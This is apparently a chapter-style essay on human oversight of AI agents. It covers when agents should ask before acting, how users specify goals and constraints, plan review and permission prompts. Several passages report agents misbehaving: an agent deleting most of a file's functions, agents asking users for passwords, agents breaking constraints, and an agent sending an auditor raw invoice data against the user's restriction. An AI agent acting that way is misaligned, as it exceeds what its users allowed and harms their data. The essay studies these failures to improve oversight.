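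By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software beneath a predictable interface, like the systems that adjust a car's engine while the driver steps on the gas. Responsibility was still hard to assign. A colleague photographed one of the debates with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly every picture was blurred because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, for not explaining the camera; the colleague, who had used it; and perhaps the manufacturer.

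### When to ask and when to act

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, tried to combine the two approaches by letting both the user and the system take the initiative. His test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud. It waited longer if the user said "hmmm", and if nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

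Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A simplified version needs three quantities besides the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the gain from taking it if they do, and L the loss from taking it if they don't. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting is worth

pB − (1 − p)L,

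which is positive when p is greater than L/(L + B). The larger the possible loss compared with the gain, the more certain the agent has to be.

Suppose the agent can ask first, asking reduces the total value by c, and the user's answer is reliable. The agent will then act only when the user wants it to, so asking is worth pB − c. Asking is better than acting without asking when c is less than (1 − p)L, or when p is below 1 − c/L. It is better than doing nothing when pB exceeds c, or when p is above c/B. The comparison between asking and acting is the same as the earlier one for checking finished work, with 1 − p as the probability of an error and a check that always finds it.

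For example, Ruth's agent has found two files that look like the same receipt and could delete one. If Ruth wants that, it saves her 5 minutes of tidying. If the files turn out to be separate receipts, she will spend 60 minutes getting a replacement from the shop. A question takes 1 minute of her time. With B = 5, L = 60 and c = 1, the expected values in minutes are:

| Probability that she wants the deletion | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
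|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −53.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −27.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 4.35 | 3.95 | 0 | Act |

An agent that can't ask should delete the file only if p exceeds 60/65, or about 0.92. If it can ask, asking is best for any p between 0.20 and about 0.98. The agent should therefore ask in most cases, even when it is quite confident, because a question takes up much less of Ruth's time than a lost receipt would. But if an interruption took up more than about 4.6 minutes of her time, asking would never be the best choice.

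Often the easiest improvement is to make mistakes less serious. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user, in line with Horvitz's advice to do less, but correctly, when uncertain. Ruth's agent could similarly move the suspected duplicate into a separate folder instead of deleting it. If that cuts the time lost to a mistake from 60 minutes to 2, the agent should ask only when p is between 0.20 and 0.50, and go ahead without asking when p is higher. Grouping questions also helps. If the agent saves up ten and Ruth answers them all in 3 minutes, each takes 0.3 minutes. Even with the original 60-minute loss, it is then worth asking whenever p is between 0.06 and 0.995.

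By these calculations, the best level of autonomy for the same task and user can be level 1 for one action, level 5 for another and level 7 for a third, depending on what the agent knows and how much harm an error would do. Timing also matters, because, as Horvitz pointed out, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, while inaction does more harm when the user is in a hurry. LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves, or just the two probabilities at which it would ask and act. Ruth does something similar if she writes "ask me before you delete anything", since she is in effect judging that the agent can never be certain enough about a deletion to skip asking.

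Estimating B and L is difficult, but a more serious weakness of the rule is that an agent with a long task must first notice that there is something to decide. LookOut avoided this problem because it had only one service to offer and one probability to estimate. An agent that misreads 6,700 kroner as 6,700 euros detects no uncertainty, so it never does the calculation. The rule also assumes that Ruth thinks before she answers, which people do less reliably as the number of questions grows.

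### What people hand over

The rule is based on time, but people have other reasons for keeping a task. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked Americans on a paid online survey platform about 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. Each person answered questions about difficulty, risk and trust for one task, then chose who should do it: a person alone, a person with AI assistance, an AI with human assistance, or an AI alone. Half of the 1,000 responses were about tasks that respondents would do themselves, and half were about tasks they would ask somebody else to do. Only the first half included questions about motivation.

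The most common choice was a person in the lead with the AI assisting. On a scale from 1 for a person alone to 4 for an AI alone, none of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more. Scheduling an important business meeting scored 3, while reading bedtime stories to your child scored 1.8, although respondents considered the reading less risky. In the rule's terms, B is negative for a parent who enjoys the reading, however good the agent becomes.

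Trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate. The correlation with confidence in the machine's ability was 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for other people's. None of the risk questions correlated significantly with willingness to delegate after correction for the number of tests, which is surprising if people weigh losses as Horvitz's rule prescribes. But each task had only about five respondents in each half of the survey, who agreed very little with one another. Each person also rated trust and preference within the same five minutes, so part of the correlation may reflect a general attitude to AI. These were opinions about imagined systems in 2019, and Lubars and Tan expected them to change.

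Shneiderman ended the 1997 debate with a plea for studies of real users doing real tasks. In *Code with Me or for Me*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. They recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions while the person does the work. None had used a coding agent, so the comparison should have favoured Copilot. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, an agent that edits files, runs programs and corrects its own code. The tasks involved researching and analysing data, adding features to existing software or fixing bugs, and the researchers chose ones that existing agents had not solved alone.

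Participants completed 25 percent of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60 percent with the agent. Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. The Copilot figure covers the whole session, but the agent figure covers only the time users spent reading its output and writing the next message. With the agent's working time included, the agent sessions took 27.9 minutes. Delegating freed some of the users' time but didn't get the job done sooner, and one participant complained of "just kind of sitting there".

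The users' opinions of the agent were less favourable than their results with it. They reported less mental effort with the agent and felt able to do things they could not have done before. But 55 percent said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and participants leaned towards using Copilot in future. One asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another had not expected ten new files of more than a thousand lines each.

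The study is small, and three of its four authors worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. It took place in spring 2025 with a model that is now several generations old, so the success rates are out of date. The preference for a less successful tool is harder to dismiss, because a better model's work isn't automatically easier to understand.

### Intended and enacted delegation

Lubars and Tan recorded what people said they would delegate, and Chen and colleagues assigned the tool to participants, so neither study measures how much of their real work people choose to hand over. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) distinguishes intended delegation, the policy a person says they would follow, from enacted delegation, the control they actually transfer during a task.

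Their own experiment measured only intentions. Fifty-six students familiar with AI each watched seven short videos, answered a question about each one and inspected an answer presented as coming from an AI. They then said how they would treat the AI on a similar task. They chose to use it and verify the result in 58.7 percent of the 392 trials, to reject it in 29.1 percent and to delegate fully in 12.2 percent. Trust strongly predicted their choices, but they still chose to verify or reject in 79 percent of the trials where they gave the AI a high trust rating. They became more willing to delegate as the session went on, without a matching rise in trust. It is unclear from the experiment whether this came from learning, growing comfort or fatigue.

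People can choose "verify" in such a survey without having to verify anything, and they may mean anything from glancing at the video to working out the answer again from scratch. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording delegation as it happens, in a trace with three parts. Scope is how much of the task the person hands over and how central that part is. Oversight is the checking they do afterwards, and recovery is whether they notice a problem and take back control. If Ruth delegates the whole claim, opens 12 of the 140 receipts, spots the kroner and corrects that row herself, her trace contains all three. The parts have to be read together, because broad delegation with a quick recovery may be better overseen than narrow delegation that nobody checks.

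Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built or tested the system that would collect these traces, but the sessions that Chen and colleagues recorded suggest what they might contain. Participants typically pasted the whole task description into both Copilot and OpenHands, so their first requests were similar in scope. They always ran the code themselves when using Copilot, but tended to ask OpenHands to run it and explain what it had changed, which delegated part of the checking too.

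## Stating the goal and agreeing on a plan

The students who pasted a whole task description into OpenHands had an advantage over most people who delegate, because the researchers had already written the task down. Ruth has to write her own description, and her agent will accept almost anything she types. A spreadsheet rejects a malformed formula, so its user at least learns that something is wrong. If Ruth types "Turn this year's receipts into an expense claim and submit it", she gets no error message to show her what is missing. The agent decides whatever she left unspecified and starts work. Natural language narrows the gulf of execution by making it easy to write an instruction that the system accepts, but writing one with enough detail is still hard.

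### The gulf of envisioning

In Norman's cycle, forming the intention is the second of seven stages. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, point out that most research on interfaces took this stage as given. A designer can make a good Bold button without knowing why anybody wants bold text. But a language model takes over specifying and executing the actions, so the intention is all that the user contributes. Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt that will produce a good result the gulf of envisioning, and they divide it into three gaps:

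- The capability gap is not knowing what the system can do, or how to break the task down so that it can do it. Ruth may not know whether the agent can open the reimbursement policy on her company's internal site.
- The instruction gap is the difficulty of putting an intention into words that get the intended result. "Leave out anything personal" might or might not exclude a hotel breakfast.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the output, which leaves the user with nothing to compare it with.

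These gaps arise because people work out much of what they want while doing a task. Writers plan a little, write a little and revise both. Someone who has made hundreds of peanut butter and jelly sandwiches will still leave out steps when dictating the recipe, because they normally rely on seeing the half-made sandwich to remember what comes next. A person who delegates gets no such reminders. They can mentally rehearse the task before writing the prompt, which Subramonyam and colleagues call envisioning, or they can state only the goal and see what the assistant produces.

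Stating only the goal is often sensible. If any decent toast will do for a colleague's retirement party, "Write a toast for Taylor" may be enough. But the user then has to judge a draft before thinking about what a good toast would contain, and people tend to polish the first version they see instead of considering others. A clearer display, the usual remedy for the gulf of evaluation, doesn't help a user who hasn't decided what they want.

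Subramonyam and colleagues' argument is theoretical, supported by older research on problem solving and an analysis of three interfaces. They also had open-ended tasks such as writing in mind. The policy determines many of the right answers in an expense claim, so Ruth's intentionality gap is probably narrower than that of someone planning a toast. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the remedies proposed since then into interfaces that help people formulate requests and models that understand their users better, and concludes that both are needed.

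### The abstraction gap

Even a user with a clear intention has to express it at a level of detail that suits the system. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) call this problem abstraction matching. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, they studied it among non-programmers who analyse data in spreadsheets. Users typed requests in English, and a model called Codex turned each request into Python code that the users never saw. Only some phrasings reliably led to the right code, and users could not tell which.

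Their remedy was a surrogate process of the kind Terry and colleagues describe, a list of numbered steps in English that the system derived from the code and the user could edit. For example, one participant had a table of Super Bowl results and asked how many the city of New Orleans had won. The code instead counted the games New Orleans had hosted. The answer was plausible, but the first step read "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", which exposed the mistake. The participant changed it to select the rows where the winner was the New Orleans Saints. The steps also taught users how to phrase later requests.

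Liu and colleagues compared translating code back into editable steps with giving users general advice on framing requests, splitting 24 participants between the two versions. Everyone solved all three tasks. The group that saw the steps took 32 minutes 38 seconds on average, against 27 minutes 51 seconds for the other group, and needed slightly more attempts on each task. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in ratings of effort and usability. The evidence for translating the code back is that participants recovered from failures by editing the steps, and reported more confidence and a better idea of what the system could do.

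Codex is several generations old, and current models can handle much looser wording. It is still useful for the system to restate the request, because this shows the user how the system interpreted it. An agent's closest equivalent is a plan, though no fixed rules tie the plan to the agent's later actions.

### What new users run into

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 first-time users of agents, most of whom used chatbots often. The researchers had reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold as AI agents and found three broad promises: operating other software, creating things such as documents, and providing research or advice. They chose one task to represent each promise. Participants planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or worked out how to spend 2,000 dollars on their own development. Each participant did two of the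 tasks while thinking aloud, using either OpenAI's Operator or Manus, both of which can control a web browser.

Participants mostly succeeded, and they liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, average ratings ran from 69.8 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. But the researchers had picked tasks that they knew the agents could do, and the novelty may have raised the scores. They also identified five barriers:

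- Participants' expectations didn't match what the agents did. When Operator asked one of them to take over the browser to sign in to a slide editor, the participant objected that "you're throwing the job back at me".
- The agents presumed trust that they hadn't earned, for instance by asking for account passwords.
- They didn't adapt to how involved each person wanted to be.
- Communicating with them was hard work in both directions, from writing the prompt to reading long logs.
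- They were poor at recognising their own limits, and sometimes repeated a failing step.

The first and fourth barriers are the most relevant to stating a goal. Shome and colleagues call the hesitation of people who didn't know what a prompt would make the agent do "prompt gambling". Some participants cautiously gave only the first step of the task, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote very long prompts to keep the agent from doing something they didn't want. One participant who asked for slides about bats got a series of photographs with hardly any text, as if the speaker were already an expert. Another described the difficulty as mutual: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

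The study had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how many of these problems are specific to agents. Shome and colleagues emphasise the difference in consequences. A user who gives a chatbot a vague prompt has to send another message, but an agent may act on a vague prompt for many steps before the user sees anything wrong.

### Outcome, constraints and stopping condition

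*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve things that people and agents have trouble conveying to each other. Three of these are things the user needs to convey to the agent: what it should achieve, which preferences it should respect on the way, and what it should do differently next time. In the paper's example of the first, an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books a luxury resort far from the meeting. In its example of the second, an agent does the job but puts confidential data in a shared document, which the user would have forbidden.

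A request can cover the first two by stating the outcome, the constraints and the point at which the agent should stop. Ruth's original sentence states only an outcome:

> Turn this year's receipts into an expense claim and submit it.

A fuller version might read:

> Prepare an expense claim in the company portal from the 140 files in my Receipts folder. Include only what the attached policy reimburses. Enter amounts in euros at the European Central Bank's rate for the date of purchase, and note the original amount and currency. If two files seem to show the same purchase, claim it once and list the pair for me. Don't change, move or delete any file. If the policy doesn't settle whether something counts, leave it out and list it with the reason. I expect about 4,000 euros in total. If your total differs by more than 500, look for the cause and tell me what you found, but don't adjust anything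 just to match. Stop when you have saved the claim as a draft. Don't submit it.

| Open question | What the agent could reasonably do with the short request | What it should do with the long one |
|---|---|---|
| Which purchases belong to "this year"? | Use the calendar year, the past twelve months or the company's financial year | Use every file in the folder |
| How should it convert kroner? | Use today's rate, the rate on the day of purchase or the card company's rate | Use the central bank's rate for the day of purchase |
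| What about two similar receipts? | Claim both, merge them or delete one | Claim the purchase once, keep both files and list them |
| Does the hotel breakfast count? | Claim it or leave it out, with or without saying so | Leave it out and list it, unless the policy settles the question |
| Is a total of 9,800 euros plausible? | Submit it | Look for the cause and report it |
| When is the job finished? | After submitting the claim | After saving a draft |

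Each action in the middle column is defensible, so a careful agent could follow the short request and still produce a claim Ruth doesn't want. The long request also includes the figure of 4,000 euros, which let her catch the kroner mistake when she did the claim by hand.

The effect of an incomplete request depends on what the user left out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks for agents that work with files and software tools. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs, and checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it respected the constraints.

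An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context added an average of 66,600 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) without improving the results. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. The drop in compliance is partly a result of the study's design, because Huang and colleagues also counted violations of rules that the agent had never received and supplied tools that made violations possible. But a user's agent can also break rules it was never given. Work with an unclear goal often stops or visibly fails, whereas an agent that is missing a constraint usually delivers something that looks finished. So if Ruth has time to write only one more sentence, a constraint such as "don't delete any file" is a better choice than a fuller description of the claim.

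Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, measured how ordinary phrasing affects agents' performance. They took 74 web tasks with precise instructions and had a language model rewrite each in the words of four invented people, such as a retired person or a manager in a hurry. The same model then played each person and answered the agent's questions. Averaged over nine models, agents met 68.9 percent of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1 percent with the rewritten ones. They did best on requests from simulated experts (50.4 percent) and worst on those from simulated older adults (40.2 percent).

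In 59.9 percent of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had raised but still got a requirement wrong, so omission was not the main cause. In another 11.2 percent, the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step, and it did. The automatic check counted this as failure because the original task included that step. In one such case, an agent drafted a job offer without sending it, and the simulated user gave it five out of five. The loss of 25 points therefore somewhat overstates how badly agents serve people, and it depends on how accurately one language model imitates varied users. Agents can evidently follow an instruction to stop before a given step, which is one of the easiest protections to write.

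The long request has weaknesses too. Ruth can write the line about exchange rates only if she remembers Copenhagen, and she is most likely to remember details like that if she has recently done the claim herself. Her rule may also be wrong. If her company requires the rate on the card statement, the agent will convert every foreign receipt at the wrong rate, and the error will be harder to see because it is consistent. Writing the request also takes time, which is hard to justify for a claim with three receipts.

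### Standing instructions

Ruth could save some of that time by writing the general rules once, as standing instructions that the agent receives with every task, such as "never delete a file without asking". Standing instructions can record lasting preferences and also address the third item on Bansal and colleagues' list, what to do differently next time. After the agent misreads the Danish hotel bill, for instance, Ruth could add "check the currency on every foreign receipt".

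Saved plans serve a similar purpose for recurring tasks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that can turn the record of a completed task, including the user's corrections, into a reusable step-by-step plan. The user can inspect and edit the plan, run it again or attach it to a similar request. This lets people state their preferences after doing the task once, when they know more about what they want.

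Standing instructions fail partly because circumstances change. If a company changes its policy in March, an agent following a plan saved in January will keep applying the old policy. A rule for one kind of task can also do harm in another, as when "never delete a file" prevents the agent from clearing up its own temporary files. Agents may also misapply feedback. In one of Bansal and colleagues' scenarios, a user reports that a program mishandles names with special characters, and the agent fixes this but breaks the sorting by date. As an agent's record of instructions and past conversations grows, the agent also has more trouble picking out what matters for the current request.

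People can correct a standing instruction only if they can see it. Bansal and colleagues cite ChatGPT's list of remembered facts, which users can read and delete, as a step in the right direction. Visibility matters more for instructions the agent has inferred than for ones the user wrote, because the user may not know the inferred ones exist. There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Bansal and colleagues' scenarios are mostly illustrations, and Mozannar and colleagues left saved plans out of their user study because it wasn't long enough to test them.

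### Letting the agent ask

If Ruth can't foresee every question, the agent could ask her. Horvitz's rule recommends asking when a question is a small burden compared with a mistake, and people seem to want to be asked. Several participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study asked for more questions when a task was vague. One wanted a restaurant search to begin with questions about the user's budget and whether they were vegan. Two preferred to get several questions at once.

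An agent can settle some ambiguities without asking. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a researcher who requests the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many authors share. The agent could ask which one the researcher means, or it could choose the Peter Clark whom the researcher has cited before. Choosing from context spares the user an interruption, but the choice is a guess, so the agent should mention it.

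How often an agent asks questions doesn't show how well it judges when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask, measures both on a set of vague and complete instructions. An agent trained with the method asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of the vague instructions. An agent that questioned every instruction would score 100 percent on this measure but would be a nuisance to use. The second measure also counts the complete instructions, where the agent should not ask, and the trained agent made the right decision 83.95 percent of the time. Agents trained with other methods asked questions at similar rates but differed widely in how well they judged when to ask.

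An agent's questions also have to be about the requirements the user left out. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the nine models asked a total of 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24 percent of those questions concerned a missing requirement. Forcing one of the models, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question wasn't enough to recover the lost performance, and neither was giving it a description of the user. The forced question may have failed for the same reason as most of the voluntary ones, which is that an agent can't easily ask about a requirement it doesn't know is missing.

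Huang and colleagues' results suggest the same. Nobody answered the agents' questions in their experiment, so they estimated the benefit of asking. Whenever an agent asked, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task, which assumes that the user's reply would have supplied everything missing. By this estimate, asking would let agents finish much of the work they had left undone but would still leave most of the constraint violations in place. An agent can tell when it has no clear goal, but it usually can't tell that there is a prohibition it hasn't been told about, so it doesn't ask. How often agents asked also depended more on the harness than on the model, so people who switch to a different product may get a different number of questions from the same model.

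*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which asking clarifying questions recovered part of the performance lost to vague instructions, and models differed widely in when they asked. An agent's silence is therefore weak evidence that Ruth's request was complete. She could ask the agent to list the assumptions it would make and the alternatives it considered. It is easier for her to correct a stated assumption, such as "I will convert at today's rate", than to notice that she never specified an exchange rate.

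### Reviewing a plan

A plan gives the user specific steps to respond to before the work starts. In Magentic-UI, the lead agent first asks a question if it finds the request unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly, describe a change in a message, or ask for a new plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts. If the agent later decides that the plan needs replacing, it asks the user for approval again.

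Mozannar and colleagues expected this to help in several ways. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent has spent an hour acting on it. It also lets users add what they know, even when their request was clear. For example, a user who asks for a Surface laptop charger may know that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official one, and can strike out a step that searches Amazon. Users may also sometimes plan better than the agent, and an agreed plan makes the agent's progress easier to follow.

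Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system on a larger scale, using 162 difficult research questions and another language model to simulate the user. Magentic-UI answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly on its own and 51.9 percent when the simulated user had extra information about how to solve each one. Plan review accounts for an unknown share of this gain, because the simulated user did more than comment on plans. It also helped when the agent got stuck, which happened in 10 percent of the tasks, and supplied the final answer in the 18 percent where the agent gave none.

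Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each, with tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. They often edited plans, usually to add personal preferences, and found this easy. Many thought the agent followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it didn't follow their changes. One complained that the agent seemed fixed on its own idea of the task and didn't adjust when the participant added an option.

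A plan may also be too coarse to reveal the decisions that matter. On three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps. A plan for Ruth's claim might have four: read the receipts, convert the amounts to euros, remove duplicates, and submit the claim. These steps are sensible, but the plan doesn't specify an exchange rate, and "remove" could mean deleting files. Ruth also couldn't tell from the plan that the agent is about to read 6,700 kroner as 6,700 euros, because that is a mistake in carrying out the plan. Adding every detail isn't a solution, since some participants already found the plans too wordy. The plan needs to include the choices Ruth might disagree with, and it can leave out the routine steps.

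### When people edit a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested whether people improve the plans they review. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result. Half could edit the agent's plan before it ran, and half had to use it as written. Within each half, the agent carried out the plan automatically for some participants, while others checked each step as it happened.

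Three of the six plans were correct and three were flawed, but all six looked orderly and covered most of the task. The plan for the currency task, for example, put the two exchanges the user wanted into one step. The software could perform only one action per step, so it would skip the second exchange. The researchers rated every plan from 1 (poor) to 5 (complete and correct). Each pair of figures in the table lists the group with automatic execution first and the group that checked each step second.

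| Task | Rating of the original plan | Average rating when people could edit | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0%, 0% | 10%, 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78%, 72% | 66%, 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44%, 42% | 36%, 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95%, 89% | 75%, 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98%, 91% | 92%, 90% |
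| Plan a trip | 5 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6%, 23% | 3%, 22% |

Editing improved one of the flawed plans, made no significant difference to another, and made the third worse. It also significantly lowered the quality of all three correct plans. Even for the currency task, where editing helped, almost nine in ten results were still wrong. The main reason seems to be that people didn't see the flaws. Among those who had to use the plans as written, between 79 and 97 percent said they trusted a flawed plan to produce the right outcome. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement. Being able to edit didn't help people tell good plans from bad ones, and it made the task more mentally demanding and frustrating.

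Editing significantly changed the share of correct results in only two tasks. It raised the share by about 11.5 percentage points for currency and lowered it by about 13.5 points for alarms. Suppose these are the typical effects of editing a flawed plan and a correct one, and let q be the share of plans that are flawed. Editing then pays on average only if

11.5q > 13.5(1 − q),

which means that q has to be above 0.54. With a planner that is right nine times in ten, the same editing would lower accuracy by about 11 points. Two tasks are far too few to rely on these figures, but the direction matters. As plans improve, people who edit them without knowing what is wrong have more to spoil and less to fix.

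The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model by current standards, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what agents do now. The flaw in the currency plan was also a peculiarity of the software, which participants knew about only from a tutorial. And because the tasks weren't their own, participants couldn't add personal preferences, which Mozannar and colleagues' users added to plans most often. The finding that people trust a well-organised plan is likely to stay true for longer, since newer models write more convincingly. Ruth should probably edit a plan where she knows something the agent doesn't, such as the company's rule on exchange rates, and leave alone the steps that merely look improvable.

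About a third of the runs that started from a plan with the top rating still ended in a wrong result. In the trip task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that contradicted the request, and people could correct this only if they checked its steps as it worked.

### Planning during the work

Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. One of them suggested a loop of planning, testing and observing instead. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for researchers that works this way. It puts the plan inside the user's project document, as a list of steps that the user can edit, run one at a time and run again. The user can also correct the result of a step, for example by adding papers that a search missed, before the next step uses it. Each step belongs to either the agent or the user, and the agent pauses when it reaches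 one of the user's steps.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent, using open questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3 for chat), and none found it harder to steer. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. Participants spent 54.1 percent of the session just reading the output with chat, but 33.6 percent with Cocoa, where they spent more of their time making changes. They edited 28 of the 86 steps and reassigned 15.

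Several participants changed later steps because of the results of earlier ones, and some added follow-up questions they could not have written at the start. This fits Suchman's view that part of what people want emerges during the work, although Feng and colleagues didn't count how many changes people could have specified in advance. They also didn't measure whether the results were more accurate. Because the comparison was with a chat window that had no plan, the study can't separate the benefit of seeing a plan from the benefit of being able to revise it midway.

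Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. In the lab, most had given nearly every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some because time was short. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading important papers closely and deciding what was new about an idea. One researcher often kept the last step of a plan because it concerned the project's main innovation, and the agent would have had no earlier work to draw on.

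Ruth could divide her claim in the same way, even with an agent that has no such interface. She could ask it to read the receipts and stop, look through the list of amounts and currencies, and only then agree on rules for conversion, duplicates and breakfasts. By then she would have seen the 6,700 kroner for the Copenhagen hotel. She would have to return to the task, and the agent would sit idle until she did, so this makes most sense when an early result is likely to change what she wants.

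## Approving individual actions

Even if Ruth settles the rules for currencies and duplicates beforehand, her agent will reach steps the plan didn't specify, such as running a small program it has just written. Many products handle these steps with a permission prompt, a request that the person allow or refuse one particular action. The harness holds the action until Ruth answers, and if she refuses, the model has to find another way. Many prompts also let her allow all later actions of the same kind.

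This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only with approval. In Norman's terms, answering the prompt involves a small amount of execution but is mostly evaluation, and Ruth has to evaluate an outcome that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the coding agent's original default, which was to request approval for every file change and every command.

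### What a person needs to know

A prompt usually shows the text of the proposed command. If Ruth's agent wants to run a script named "tidy_receipts", the prompt looks the same whether the script renames her files or deletes half of them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming, a routine command that clears temporary files and rebuilds the software. The command follows instructions stored in the project folder, so nobody can tell from reading it what it will delete. In one folder it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history.

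Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found the same problem in 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The way users handled approvals contributed to 105 of these. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a sound decision.

Sometimes even a full description of an action isn't enough to judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file named report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. To see why they should refuse, the user has to connect the request with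 that earlier step and with their own instruction.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that makes this connection. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action as recorded by software that doesn't rely on the agent's account, states the combined consequence in a sentence or two, and links it to the evidence. They tested this prompt against three simpler ones with 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

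| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

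Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising it may not have helped, since the range of plausible differences between the last two versions includes zero. When a violation ran through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

The better prompt also took twice as long to answer as the simplest one. If Ruth's agent used the better prompt for each of her 140 receipts, she would spend about 77 minutes answering. She could answer a few properly, but answering all 140 would use up much of the time she hoped to save.

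### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve when prompts keep coming. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, while 33.6 percent said they skim and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because they were reporting their own lapses. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

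About three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they look harder at unexpected ones. But this selective care works only if the dangerous request looks different from the rest.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

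Most of the requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because people may reject a plan just to ask for an approach they prefer. Measuring attention requires showing people requests they should refuse and counting how many they refuse.

### Ways to ask less often

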